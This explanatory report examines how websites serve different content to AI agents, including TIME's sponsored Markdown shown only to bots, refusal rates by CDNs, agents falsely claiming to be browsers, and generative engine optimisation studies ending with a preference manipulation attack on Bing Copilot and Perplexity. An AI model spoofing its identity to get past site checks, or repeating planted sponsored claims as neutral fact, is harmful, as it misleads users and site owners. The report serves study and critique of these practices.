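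Between 3.2% and 4.6% of sites altered a page for a given AI name, but 2.9% did so for the unknown bot. Only the difference, 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points, is specific to AI names. Some of it is harmless, such as pages a server assembles in advance for crawlers. Sites served shorter or replaced pages to the unknown bot about as often as to the AI visitors, which suggests many sites have a different version for anything that isn't a browser.

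Chen and colleagues then looked for text that was written for AI systems and not sent to browsers. A language model flagged 177 sites, mostly because of block notices and sign-in prompts, so the researchers reviewed the candidates by hand. They found four genuine cases, fewer than one site in a thousand. Two sites served documentation for coding agents, and one added an introduction for AI readers of its documentation. The fourth, a news publisher, served sponsored text. *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In* (Schmalbach, 2026) had already reported this practice at TIME.

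Most text aimed at AI systems was available to everyone. Seventy-seven sites sent AI visitors a copy containing phrases typical of instructions or promotion for AI readers, and 76 of those sites sent browsers the same text.

A smaller test in August 2026 also found little sign of special treatment. *content-parity* (2026), a tool by the developer Zulwatha, compared what 300 sites returned to requests with and without a cryptographic signature. The content differed on only 9 of the 239 sites where a comparison was possible. One of 281 pages contained text for AI agents that was hidden from human readers, but it sent that text to every visitor. The signatures used the developer's own key, so the test does not show how sites treat signed visits from a company such as OpenAI.

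The page a visitor receives can depend much more on its software than on the name it gives. ModPageSpeed's *Can AI read your website?* compared the raw HTML of 711 heavily linked sites with the finished pages in a browser. On 57% of them, a program that did not run JavaScript received an almost empty page. Chen and colleagues' main comparison leaves this effect out, because their program did not run scripts whether it called itself ChatGPT-User or Chrome. The program received the same page under both names on 74% of the popular sites, but a person with a real browser may have seen much more.

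### Who refuses, and whom

CDNs enforce most of the refusals. Cloudflare and Akamai served 49% of the sites in the study but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Most refusals were standard "forbidden" errors, and 3.9% were requests for payment.

Sites behind Akamai refused the unknown bot 32% of the time and ChatGPT-User 45% of the time, which suggests that their rules target bots in general. Sites behind Cloudflare refused the unknown bot only 0.9% of the time but ChatGPT-User 27% of the time, so their rules apparently look for AI names. The low rate for the unknown bot is a little surprising, because Lee and Becker write in *Your site, your rules*, Cloudflare's account of its new settings, that the company blocks unverified bots by default. A program with an unfamiliar name and a connection like Chrome's probably doesn't match anything on Cloudflare's list of bots.

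Cloudflare changed its defaults a month before the study. From 15 September 2026, sites new to Cloudflare block training crawlers and agents on pages with advertisements, unless the owner chooses otherwise, but still allow search crawlers. Lee and Becker reason that an advertisement shows the owner wanted a person to see the page. The new default probably explains few of the refusals by popular sites, because most of those sites would have joined Cloudflare earlier.

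Chen and colleagues also sampled 2,047 less popular sites, ranked between 10,000 and one million. These sites refused the training crawlers GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot 19.7% to 22.1% of the time, but the user-triggered fetchers only 7.8% to 10.9% of the time.

On all of these visits, the researchers' program used names that belong to other programs. It could call itself Claude-User, but it could not send requests from Anthropic's IP addresses, so a site that checked the address would detect the false name. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers had the real Claude open 326 pages with its own fetching tool, including 180 that had refused their program.

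The real fetcher received 77% of those 180 pages. It declined to open another 14% because of robots.txt or another opt-out, and the sites blocked only 2%. Most of the sites had therefore refused the copy because it couldn't prove it was Claude. If the 77% holds for all of the 17.7% of sites that refused the copy, the real fetcher fails on roughly 4% of popular sites, mostly because it respects an opt-out.

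The result also suggests that few of these owners had decided to keep agents out. According to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*, the option to block agents applies to both verified and unverified agents. An owner who had chosen it would have blocked the real Claude too, but Claude received 80% of the pages behind Cloudflare that were denied to the copy. Chen and colleagues tested only one company's fetcher, though, and CDNs may treat others differently.

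In 88% of the cases where a site refused a user-triggered fetcher, the site's robots.txt did not exclude that fetcher. A robots.txt file can exclude ChatGPT-User by name, but it can't require a visitor using that name to prove its identity. A CDN can enforce that requirement, and the site's owner may not know about it. Of the sites whose robots.txt does exclude a fetcher, 62% still served the page and left the fetcher to decide whether to comply. A survey of robots.txt files would therefore miss most of the refusals that Chen and colleagues measured and count many exclusions that sites don't enforce.

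### The cost of an honest name

An agent that can't prove its identity gets into more sites if it falsely claims to be an ordinary browser. Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,028 sites by varying both the visiting software and the name it gave, with an ordinary person's browser as the baseline. Of these sites, 19.3% refused a full browser that called itself ChatGPT-User, while 10.4% refused a simple program without JavaScript that called itself Chrome.

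When the simple program claimed to be Chrome, 61% of the refusals it had received under AI names disappeared on the university network and 69% on a home connection. The researchers call this the "spoofing dividend".

Large AI companies lose little access by identifying their bots honestly, because CDNs can recognise their published addresses. A researcher or small developer whose agent runs on a rented cloud machine loses much more. Lee and Becker write that Cloudflare wants a web where "being honest about what you do earns you more access, not less". But Chen and colleagues found that honesty earned less access for operators without recognised addresses, and that even an invented bot name worked better than a famous one.

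Chen and colleagues favour signed requests, such as those of Web Bot Auth, because any operator can create a key. IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), an August draft, likewise aims to let sites recognise agents, large or small, without prior arrangement. But to have a bot verified by Cloudflare, an operator must also show that it represents itself honestly and does not abuse its access. Lee and Becker concede that this kind of trust may not extend beyond users "who can afford to be identifiable".

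Recognising an agent doesn't identify the person using it. A site that blocks a popular agent because of one abusive user also blocks everyone else who uses it. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that sites can now use a hashed, or scrambled, user ID to act against a single account behind a shared agent. A coalition with unnamed members is taking the wider question of agent identity to the Internet Engineering Task Force.

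Because cloaking depends on recognising the agent, Zychlinski advises developers to vary their agents' technical fingerprints so that they blend in with human visitors, which is almost the opposite of verification. An agent that hides its identity is harder to target, but sites can't distinguish it from an abusive scraper. Proving its identity lets an agent open more pages, but also shows a dishonest site which visitor to deceive.

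To get some of both benefits, Chen and colleagues suggest that an answer engine fetch a page twice, once under its own name and once as a browser, and flag any text that appears only in the copy served under its own name. This would have exposed SPLX's false biography. But it would double the requests for each page checked, and many site owners regard it as evasion when an answer engine identifies itself as a browser.

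### How different pages change the answers

A difference between two copies of a page matters to users only if it changes what the agent tells them. Chen and colleagues tested this on 331 altered pages and 38 refusals, using the same six models as in their llms.txt experiment. Each model wrote a three-sentence summary of the page and answered a question about what the site offered, working separately from three copies: the first Chrome copy, the last Chrome copy and the copy sent to a visitor with an AI name. Another model judged whether the answers would give a user materially different information.

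Answers from the two Chrome copies also differed in up to 25% of comparisons, because pages change and a model may emphasise different facts. The researchers subtracted this rate to isolate the effect of the AI copy. The ranges show the lowest and highest results among the six models.

| What the AI visitor received | Increase in materially different answers |
|---|---|
| A refusal | 83–100 percentage points |
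| A shortened page | 61–78 points |
| A different page | 31–60 points |

The result for refusals is unsurprising because the models had only an error or block page to work from. A real agent could tell its user that it couldn't open the page, or look for the same information elsewhere, but neither is guaranteed to work. Vercel, a web hosting company, ran 190 controlled fetches with the research lab ora.ai and found that a "forbidden" error or text that needed JavaScript to appear could prevent a program from retrieving the answer to a question.

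Shortened pages are harder for an agent to handle because they may look complete. If the museum's page for agents left out the free-entry day, the agent could report the ordinary ticket price with no sign that anything was missing. A stronger model than the six tested might recognise block pages more reliably, but it could not recover text missing from a shortened page either.

The results for shortened pages also depend somewhat on which model is the judge. A second model's judgments matched the first's in 88% of comparisons and put the increase for these pages at 58 to 68 points. That increase is still large but applies only to the small share of sites that alter their pages. Refusals are much more common, so they probably change more answers, at least for agents that can't prove their identity.

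### What the study could miss

The measurements cover one week. When Chen and colleagues returned four or five days later, 98.6% of the refusals and 90% of the alterations for AI names recurred. Over a longer period, the figures could change quickly because a new default at one CDN can affect thousands of sites.

The comparison also covers only text, so the study would not detect a shop that showed agents a different product photo, or a price inside an image. The method often missed small omissions too. When the researchers removed about a tenth of a test page, the method detected the change 42% of the time, so it might well have missed a real site that left out only its return fees.

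A more serious gap is that the tests could miss cloaking aimed only at verified visitors. A careful cloaker would check the visitor's address and send the altered page only to the real ChatGPT or Claude, so the researchers' imitations would receive the normal page. Sellers of search cloaking software already offered lists of crawler addresses for this purpose a decade ago. The test with the real Claude covered only 326 pages and mainly recorded whether the content arrived.

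The most popular sites are also an unlikely place to find criminals, because a well-known shop or newspaper has a reputation to lose. An attacker can register a new domain for a few dollars and abandon it after a week. Invernizzi and colleagues found search cloaking by looking at terms that attract fraud. A similar study of AI systems could start with the pages that answer engines cite for questions about loans, supplements or luxury goods. Chen and colleagues' results are good evidence that established sites rarely cloak against visitors that give AI names, but much weaker evidence about pages made to deceive.

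### Is a separate page for AI legitimate?

Companies already sell separate pages for AI systems as a marketing service. Scrunch's *Agent Experience Platform (AXP)* describes a parallel version of a customer's site "served invisibly to AI agents". Adobe's *AEM Cloud Service Managed CDN (Fastly)* explains how to send AI visitors to a separate service while people and search crawlers still get the ordinary site. That service can give AI systems summaries, simplified text and question-and-answer lists.

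Scrunch argues that its product is not cloaking because it makes pages clearer and excludes search crawlers such as Googlebot. This argument relies on Google's definition of cloaking, which requires an intent to manipulate search rankings and mislead users. The argument has some merit, since three of the four sites that Chen and colleagues found were giving AI systems documentation or an introduction to it, which could easily help a programmer without misleading anyone.

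But it is not always easy to distinguish making a page clearer for AI from manipulating the AI's answers. Adobe says its summaries are designed to increase a page's "likelihood of being cited", which is close to what search marketers have always wanted from a higher ranking. Google now treats attempts to manipulate the AI responses in its search results as spam. A site that doesn't serve the summaries to Googlebot may stay within Google's rules, but that doesn't protect ChatGPT users from manipulation.

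In *Quick Tip*, King (2026), who works in search marketing, argues instead for showing AI systems less than people see. He imagines a company that has spent six months collecting data. A competitor could ask a chatbot to extract the data and rewrite the page, then publish the result. King suggests loading the valuable parts with JavaScript, which most AI crawlers don't run, and blocking that script for AI visitors as a precaution. Googlebot and Bingbot would still see everything. He admits that a determined competitor can pose as a browser, and advises against hiding anything the company wants AI systems to cite.

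King's aim is reasonable, because the company has no obligation to give its data to an AI developer. But the agent and its user would have no sign that part of the page was missing, whereas an open refusal at least makes it clear that the agent has not read the page. The company could disclose the omission and still protect its data by adding a sentence to the AI copy saying that the full data is available only to human visitors.

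Google's paywall rule lets a newspaper show Google's crawler an article that most visitors can't read, provided that subscribers see the same article. The crawler's copy must match what some group of people can see. King's method fails this test for AI crawlers because no human visitor receives the shortened page. A summary written only for agents fails for the same reason.

Search companies also have practical objections to separate pages for AI. Google's Mueller asked why language models would want a page that no user sees, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Mueller Questions Need For LLM-Only Markdown Pages*. Fabrice Canel of Microsoft Bing said that Bing would crawl both versions anyway to check that they were similar. He added that pages people don't see are often neglected or broken, because nobody notices the mistakes. PPC Land (2026) presented these remarks as a ruling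 that separate pages break search policies, but neither man said this in the statements it quotes.

Search Engine Roundtable reported that Lily Ray, the search marketer who had prompted both replies, later asked what would happen when the copies for bots stopped matching what users see. One solution is to let people open those copies. If Scrunch's customers linked to their agent pages from their ordinary ones, a user who doubted an AI's answer could read the text behind it, and the pages would be just as clear to agents.

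## TIME's advertisements for AI agents

The American magazine TIME was the news publisher that Chen and colleagues found sending sponsored text only to AI visitors. In June 2026 it began converting all its web pages to Markdown. According to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*, TIME hoped that this would make the pages easier for AI systems to read and so lead them to mention the magazine more often. Ponsford (2026), in *Time and Axios turn AI prominence into advertising revenue*, reports that by 23 June TIME was already making money from sponsored content on the bots' version of its site. Its chief operating officer, Mark Howard, described the arrangement that day at an advertising festival in Cannes.

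The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026) dates the first advertisements written for AI agents to 28 July. The buyers were the online-only bank Ally and the Project Management Institute (PMI), an association for project managers. Mobian, an advertising technology start-up in New York, converts the pages and writes the advertisements from a brief, and the client approves them. TIME puts at most one on a page and charges a premium but has not disclosed the price. An advertiser can choose pages by subject or date, or appear with one of the magazine's well-known lists, which attract many bots.

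Mobian's chief executive, Jonah Goodhart, told Digiday that an ordinary advertisement influences one person, while a change in what ChatGPT says about a brand could reach everyone who asks.

### Who receives the advertisements

Digiday described the business but not how TIME delivers the pages. Lane (2026) worked this out in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents* by requesting the same pages under different client names. TIME's CDN, Fastly, identifies the visitor and chooses whether to send HTML or Markdown. The Markdown version has no separate URL, the HTML doesn't link to it, and requesting it through content negotiation doesn't work.

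| Declared name | What TIME sent |
|---|---|
| Chrome | The ordinary HTML page |
| Googlebot, Bingbot | The same HTML page |
| GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot, ChatGPT-User | Markdown, sometimes with an advertisement |
| ClaudeBot, Claude-User | Markdown, sometimes with an advertisement |
| PerplexityBot | Markdown, sometimes with an advertisement |
| Common Crawl's and Meta's crawlers | An error (406) and an empty page |

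When Lane sent requests from a Python program under the names GPTBot, ChatGPT-User and Claude-User, all three received Markdown and advertisements. TIME had refused the same names when he used curl, a common download tool, and he had mistakenly concluded that it was turning away training crawlers and live fetches and serving advertisements only to the crawlers behind AI search. Changing the other details of the request made no difference, so Lane suspects that the technical fingerprint of curl's encrypted connection caused the refusals. Fastly apparently rejects a visitor that claims to be a bot but connects like a simple script.

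Two days later, Schmalbach also got errors for GPTBot and ChatGPT-User and attributed them to TIME's policy, but he had probably run into the same problem. His other results agree with Lane's. According to MarTech's *Time’s AI-only ads may be marketing’s next frontier*, The Register, a technology news site, also reproduced the finding.

All these testers were imitating bots, so they can't be certain what the real ones receive. But Howard has confirmed the general arrangement and says TIME admits about 70 agents. TIME's llms.txt file, however, allows only OpenAI, Perplexity, Scale and ElevenLabs. Visitors using the names of Anthropic's bots still get the Markdown and the advertisements.

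Lane thinks TIME sends Googlebot the ordinary page because Google has long penalized cloaking. Google uses Googlebot for both search and AI, so if the real Googlebot also gets the ordinary page, the advertisements should not reach Google's AI answers by this route.

### What the advertisements contain

Lane found an advertisement between the headline and the article on about a quarter of the Markdown pages he requested. It took up 41% to 70% of the bytes on those pages. PMI's advertisement was about 20 KB, on pages of about 30 KB. These shares somewhat overstate how much advertising there is to read, because at least Ally's advertisement also includes a block of structured data that probably repeats its questions and answers.

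Ally's advertisement opens with a line labelling it as sponsored content. A short description of the bank follows, then two tables of facts, a list of claims, seven questions with answers, the structured data and some legal disclaimers. People might well ask a chatbot many of these questions, such as "Which banks offer early direct deposit?" Each answer names Ally first and is vague about its competitors. Schmalbach also found a question that people are less likely to ask, "What bank is built for life today?" The answer given is that Ally describes itself as the only one.

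This format suits retrieval systems because a chunk that already contains the user's question has a good chance of ranking high. The tables also have a source column, which makes the claims look like checked facts, but Lane found that the links lead to Ally's own website. The links first pass through tracked addresses on TIME's site, so TIME can connect a click with a particular delivery of the advertisement.

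### How the label gets lost

Suppose a 30 KB page contains a 20 KB advertisement, and a retrieval system cuts the page into 2 KB chunks. The advertisement fills ten of the fifteen chunks, but only the first contains the words "sponsored content". The other nine contain only the advertiser's text and are stored under TIME's address.

If the system picked three of the ten advertising chunks at random, the chance of missing the labelled one would be:

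(9/10) × (8/9) × (7/8) = 0.7

The real chance is probably higher, because retrieval selects chunks that match the question rather than picking them at random. A question about early direct deposit matches the chunk that answers it much better than the one that introduces the bank.

Other parts of the advertisement may help the model recognize it as advertising. Marketing Brew's *Some companies are using ads to influence AI agents* says that Ally's advertisement ends with a notice that it is over, which would help identify the last chunk. A phrase such as "Ally describes itself as" also shows whose opinion it is, though not that Ally paid for the space.

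An agent that reads the whole page sees the label. One page Schmalbach fetched was 13,409 bytes and, according to Mobian's count, 3,323 tokens, or about four bytes per token. A 30 KB page would therefore have about 7,500 tokens, which a current model can easily read at once. A system is most likely to miss the label when it retrieves chunks of pages from a search index.

Even a model that sees the label may leave it out of the answer. Fast Company Middle East's *The next ad market may be built for machines* argues that disclosure has to work "as data, not just a label". To do that, the AI system would have to recognise the text as commercial, keep that information while processing the page, and tell the user when the text affected the answer, but no settled standard requires any of these steps.

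TIME could reduce the problem by putting a line such as "Paid for by Ally Bank" inside every answer, since it can't know where a system will cut the page. The line takes about 25 bytes, so adding it to each of the ten chunks would lengthen the advertisement by only about 1%. Oasy, an Amsterdam start-up that sells similar advertisements, tries to keep each message and its disclosure in a single chunk, according to its co-founder Choy Travers in The Media Copilot's *Can publishers sell ads to bots?* (2026).

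### The dispute with Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company that licenses TIME's articles, blocked the ads less than two weeks after Digiday's first report. In Digiday's *Perplexity blocks Time’s ads served to AI agents, calling them ‘deceptive’*, Perplexity's communications chief, Jesse Dwyer, warned that publishers that use such ads risk a lower trust score in the company's search index. That could make all of a publisher's articles less prominent, not just the pages with ads. Perplexity did not explain what it considers deceptive or how it blocks the text.

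Howard says TIME met with Perplexity and went through the Markdown and HTML versions side by side. He calls the format "the most transparent and cleanest way" to give a crawler the information. TIME labeled the advertisements although no rule required it, and marks where they begin and end. Howard and Goodhart also point out that AI agents already encounter advertisements on ordinary web pages.

Goodhart also argues that models get facts about brands wrong, and that the brands can supply correct ones. A model can then evaluate the information and "use it or not". This is reasonable for a fact like Ally's founding date, which the bank surely knows. It is much less convincing for another question in the advertisement, "What bank is best for everyday spending and saving?" Ally can't verify the answer, and it has little reason to mention a rival with a better offer.

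Perplexity's crawler receives the label, so "deceptive" doesn't describe TIME's treatment of the crawler very well. The word better describes what may happen to Perplexity's users, who could read Ally's claims as TIME's reporting. Perplexity is partly responsible for that, because its software selects the passages and writes the answer. Travers goes further and holds the AI companies responsible whenever their systems remove a label.

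But TIME also makes the claims hard to check. Schmalbach found Ally's advertisement in the bots' copy of a page on the best inventions of 2025, but the version for people did not mention the bank, so a user who followed a citation there would find only the inventions. As with Scrunch's agent pages, a link from the ordinary page would fix this without making the advertisement less effective on AI systems.

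Publishers and AI companies both have money at stake. Publishers complain that AI companies take their articles and send back few readers, and Travers says licensing deals will leave out more than 90% of them. Shiv Gupta, who runs a training company for advertising staff, told Digiday that Perplexity wants control over how its service makes money. Steven Liss, who co-founded a company that sells advertising in AI products, thinks Perplexity's stance may lead publishers to block its crawlers.

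### Do AI systems store the advertisements?

Howard hopes to get brands' facts into what he calls the "knowledge layer" of AI systems. He believes agents keep what they read, which would make an advertisement shown to an agent worth more than one shown to a person. His evidence is that some TIME articles get more referrals from AI systems than citations. "You can't have more referrals than you have citations", he told The Media Copilot. "So clearly they're storing the information."

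A referral is a visit from someone who clicked a link in an AI answer, and a citation is normally the link itself. TIME can count referrals in its own logs, but only the AI companies know how often their answers cite TIME. Outsiders usually estimate citations by asking AI systems test questions. Suppose a tracking firm finds an article cited in 50 test answers, while real users see it cited 20,000 times and click 1% of the time. TIME would then record 200 referrals while the firm counted only 50 citations, even if no AI system had stored anything.

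Storage would not explain the gap either, because an answer based on a stored page can produce a referral only if it includes a link, and that link is also a citation. Howard's reasoning works better if he uses "citations" to mean the times a bot fetched the page, because one stored copy can serve many answers. But search indexes have always stored pages this way. They also replace old copies when their crawlers return, so the advertisement would eventually disappear from the index after the campaign ended.

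Models could retain the advertisements for longer if they were trained on them. TIME sent the advertisements to visitors calling themselves GPTBot and ClaudeBot, which collect training data, and ordinary deduplication might not remove the repeated copies. Two 30 KB pages with different articles and the same 20 KB advertisement share 20 KB out of 40 KB of distinct text, so their Jaccard similarity is about 0.5. A developer who removed only pages with a similarity above, say, 0.8 would keep both, but a filter that looks for repeated passages would catch the advertisement. There is no public evidence that any company has trained a model on these pages.

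### Do the advertisements change answers?

Mobian measures results by putting the advertisement's questions to AI search engines and tracking how often the brand appears and how favourably and accurately it is described. In August, Goodhart called the response "extremely positive", but he was referring to conversations and gave no figures. Howard spoke to The Media Copilot in September about a month of data on "causal lift", the change that the advertisements themselves cause. Neither company seems to have published a controlled test.

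Ally's score could also rise because of another campaign or an update to an AI company's model, so a rise alone would not show that the advertisements worked. To test them, Mobian could write twenty questions, advertise answers to ten chosen at random, and compare Ally's position in the two groups. If it improved only for the advertised questions, the advertisements would be the likely cause. The test would be more convincing if someone else ran it, since Mobian makes the advertisements.

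The llms.txt experiment by Chen and colleagues makes it plausible that the advertisements have some effect. But the models in that test always received the site's text, while Ally's advertisement has to compete with everything else a search index holds about banks. Ally has found that customers who arrive from AI systems are more likely to sign up. This gives the bank a good reason to want AI recommendations, but it does not show that the advertisements produce them.

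TIME's own count is a poor substitute for such evidence. Its server gives every delivery of an advertisement a new identification number, so Lane created new "impressions" just by pretending to be a bot. Howard says that Perplexity's crawlers have not slowed since the dispute, so unless TIME filters its figures, it may be counting deliveries to a company that throws the advertisements away. Travers admits that measurement is the main weakness of his business too, and compares the advertisements to billboards beside a motorway.

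This has not put brands off. By late October, TIME had held more than 30 meetings with interested companies, and several new advertisers were launching campaigns, according to Le Fil IA's *Pourquoi les éditeurs ajoutent des publicités invisibles destinées aux agents IA* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report in The Information.

### Disclosure rules

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not seem to have announced policies on advertisements of this kind. Pachal (2026), in *Sponsored labels in AI answers miss the bigger trust problem*, writes that OpenAI has so far responded to the question of disclosure by linking to its sources. That works when the source shows readers who paid for it, but a link to TIME opens a page without the advertisement.

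Pachal doubts that labels in AI answers would help much. Many publishers of product reviews earn a fee when a reader buys something, and a study he cites found that 86% of AI answers about products drew on at least one page with a commercial disclosure. If nearly every shopping answer carried a label, people would probably stop noticing it. They might also assume that the AI company had received the money. Pachal thinks it matters more whether the agent is loyal to its user and can judge a source's motives. He has an interest in the subject because he hosts the podcast of The Media Copilot, a site that uses Oasy's software. His objection is weaker for advertisements that only AI systems can see, because a label used only for those would be rare enough for people to notice, and users have no other way to find out about them.

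The European Union may soon require disclosure in some cases. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law. Article 26 would require AI shopping agents to disclose paid suggestions, according to *United bans AI agents from bookings as Brussels targets paid AI picks* (Rijo, 2026). The proposal covers software that can decide and act with legal effect without human intervention (Dolejš, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*). This would probably include an agent that can open a bank account for its user, even if the user approves each step, but not a chatbot that only answers a question about banks.

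It is also unclear whether "paid" would include Ally's payments, which go to TIME and not to the company that runs the agent. A rule covering only payments to the agent's provider would not apply to TIME's advertisements. If the rule also covered payments to publishers, the provider could comply only if its software had recognised and kept the label.

The general ban on misleading consumers might apply instead. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would keep the existing rules on misleading statements and omissions, which also apply to foreign companies that target consumers in the EU. But these rules concern how businesses treat consumers, and TIME shows its advertisements to software, so a regulator would probably have to show that the advertisements misled the people who read the resulting answers.

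None of this is law yet. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and that the rules would apply only 12 months after they enter into force. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for widespread breaches.

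## Search optimisation aimed at AI answers

Ally pays TIME to put its claims in front of AI systems. A company can also rewrite its own pages so that answer engines cite or favour them more, a practice called generative engine optimisation (GEO). Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues introduced the term in *GEO* (2023), which they presented at KDD, a data-mining conference, in 2024. They modelled the name on search engine optimisation (SEO), the older practice of changing a site so its pages rank higher in search results.

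### Measuring a source's share of an answer

A search engine gives each page a rank, but an answer engine combines several pages into one text. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore measured how much of an answer cites a given source. They gave earlier sentences more weight because people are more likely to read them. The visibility of a source c is:

V(c) = Σ |s| · e^(−p/N) / Σ |s|

The upper sum covers the sentences that cite c, and the lower sum covers the whole answer. Here |s| is the number of words in a sentence, p is its position and N is the number of sentences. If a sentence cites two sources, half its words count towards each. The researchers then scaled the scores to add up to 100% across all the sources in an answer.

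Suppose an answer about a harbour town has four sentences of 20 words, each citing a different site. After weighting by position, the sentences count as 15.6, 12.1, 9.4 and 7.4 words, or 44.5 in total. If the last sentence cites a small museum's site, the museum's visibility is 7.4 / 44.5, or about 17%. If the first sentence cites it instead, its visibility is 35%.

For the main test, Aggarwal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, the top five Google results for each of 1,000 questions. They then had a language model rewrite one of the five pages and generated the answers again. They tried nine kinds of rewriting.

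| Change to the page | Average visibility |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| More keywords from the question | 17.7% |
| Unusual words | 20.5% |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3% |
| Simpler language | 22.0% |
| Technical terms | 22.7% |
| References to sources | 24.6% |
| More fluent text | 24.7% |
| Statistics | 25.2% |
| Quotations | 27.2% |

Adding quotations increased the page's visibility by about 41% relative to the original. This is the source of the common claim that GEO can raise visibility by "up to 40%". Adding keywords, an old SEO technique, reduced visibility.

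Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, points out that the test behind the 40% figure could not show whether rewriting helps an answer engine find a page, because the rewritten page was already one of the five in the model's context. The test also did not count clicks. Aggarwal and colleagues also tested Perplexity, where quotations raised visibility from 24.1% to 29.1%, but they uploaded the pages as files instead of letting Perplexity search for them.

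The test also did not strictly require the additions to be true. In one example, the rewriting model attributed a claim about Swiss chocolate consumption to a survey by "The International Chocolate Consumption Research Group", and the page's visibility rose by 132.4%.

### Later tests of rewriting

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) found much smaller effects. It tested rewriting on about 1,900 questions and 16,000 documents, including product descriptions, news articles and debates. It measured how many places a document moved up in the order of citations, rather than counting words. Of 54 combinations of method and subject, only three brought a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. NAVER, a South Korean company that runs a search engine, supported the study and employs one of its authors.

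The most successful method, inspired by llms.txt, put a short Markdown summary at the top of the document. For shop products, this moved the citation up by 0.36 places on average. It improved the position of 26.2% of products, worsened it for 12.8% and didn't change it for the rest. Placing an unchanged document first in the model's context moved its citation up by 2.77 places.

Puerto and colleagues say their results differ from the earlier study's because the two used different measures, and a model can write more about a source without citing it sooner. They also say that Aggarwal and colleagues' position-weighted scores generally fell, but the published averages rose for eight of the nine methods. The two studies are compatible if rewriting often gets a page more words in an answer but seldom gets it cited first.

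Rewriting can also make a page harder to find. Martinez breaks down the chance of a citation into three parts:

P(cited) = P(search) × P(retrieved | search) × P(cited | retrieved)

Suppose the engine always searches, retrieves the museum's page 20% of the time, and cites the page 30% of the time when it retrieves it. The museum then appears in 6% of answers. If a rewrite raises the citation rate to 40% but lowers the retrieval rate to 14%, the museum appears in only 5.6% of answers. A test that begins after retrieval would still show a large gain, from 30% to 40%.

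*SAGEO Arena* (2026) included the search step in its test and found losses from rewriting a page's main text. According to Martinez, the test used about 171,000 documents, and the rewriting reduced a page's presence in the top 20 results by about 9% and its final citations by 6%.

Evidence about visits to websites is weaker still. Martinez describes a site whose referrals from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold after its owner optimised some of the pages. Referrals to the unoptimised pages grew 3.5-fold anyway, because more people were using ChatGPT.

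### What live answer engines cite

For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent questions about American home internet services to the live engines ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity every day from 24 June to 21 September 2026. The 651 questions came from a monitoring platform that the researchers run, whose users had them written for a fibre internet provider.

Marketers often advise website owners to add an FAQ block. Across all websites, pages with one had 18.1% more citations. But compared with other pages on the same website, they had 3.4% fewer, a difference small enough to be chance. FAQ blocks are more common on websites that the engines already cite often. The same comparison removed the apparent benefits of summary boxes, author details, faster loading and structured data (code that labels a page's contents for machines).

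Only matching the user's question had a robust effect on citations. A page whose best paragraph matched the questions one standard deviation better had 15.5% more citations than others on its site. For the museum, this would support adding a paragraph that plainly answers "Is the museum open on Mondays in winter?"

Even this has limited influence, because the page first has to come up in the engine's own search. ChatGPT retrieved 26 pages per question on average and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages its search ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. How often and how high the search ranked a page explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages on the same site, while all the measured properties of the pages together explained 2.8%.

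Site owners can't use the 32% figure to work out how to rank higher, because ChatGPT turns each question into about four new searches, with different wording each time, and most of its ranking signals are unknown. Chen and Koudas also used small models through the companies' APIs, so the ChatGPT app may behave differently.

A company's reputation can matter as much as its pages. In a separate experiment, Chen and Koudas gave the model behind ChatGPT five product descriptions and told it that the brand names had been assigned at random. The same description still reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. A small company that rewrites its page still can't change what a model has already learned about its competitors.

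### When competitors do the same

Aggarwal and colleagues define visibility as a share of a fixed total, so one page can gain only if others lose. When they added references to all five pages at once, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115.1% on average, and the page ranked first lost 30.3%. They argue that GEO could help small publishers compete with large ones. The fifth page starts from a smaller share, so the percentages make the change look larger than it is. If it began at 8% and the first page at 30%, they would end at about 17% and 21%.

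Puerto and colleagues varied the number of documents that used the same method. Early adopters gained the most, and the average gain shrank towards zero as the rest adopted it.

Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues at Capital One, an American bank, show in *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) why an owner might feel forced to optimise anyway. In their tests, an unoptimised page had an average visibility score of 20.03 when none of its four rivals optimised, but 17.99 across all tests with zero to four optimising rivals. When all four rivals optimised, even a page that used one of the standard methods scored below 20.03, leaving its owner worse off than if nobody had optimised.

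Sourirajan and colleagues trained a model to read the competing pages and choose a combination of changes that the rivals had not already used. The method scored 32.62 without competition and lost only 11.4% of that when all four rivals optimised. The rivals used older methods, so the advantage would probably shrink if they had the new one too.

The rewritten pages also moved further from their originals, and a model's rating of their faithfulness fell from 8.29 to 4.90. Sourirajan and colleagues had told the rewriting model not to invent quotations, sources or numbers, and they note that the rating also penalises true additions. Because the rating can't distinguish true additions from false ones, the fall is a reason to check such pages before publishing them, especially since later models may train on them.

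### Making a model prefer one product

Some sellers may go beyond improving their own pages and write text intended to make a model choose their product over another. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested this technique, which they called a preference manipulation attack, in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. They tested it on two AI search services, Bing Copilot and Perplexity, and on the plugin systems of GPT-4 and Claude 3, in which a model chooses between outside programs.

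For the search tests, the researchers set up 50 web pages about invented cameras, books and news stories. They asked the services to search that site because the pages would not have ranked highly on their own. Bing at first recommended both of two similar cameras every time. After the researchers added manipulative text to one camera's page, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other, because it dropped the competitor from many of its answers.

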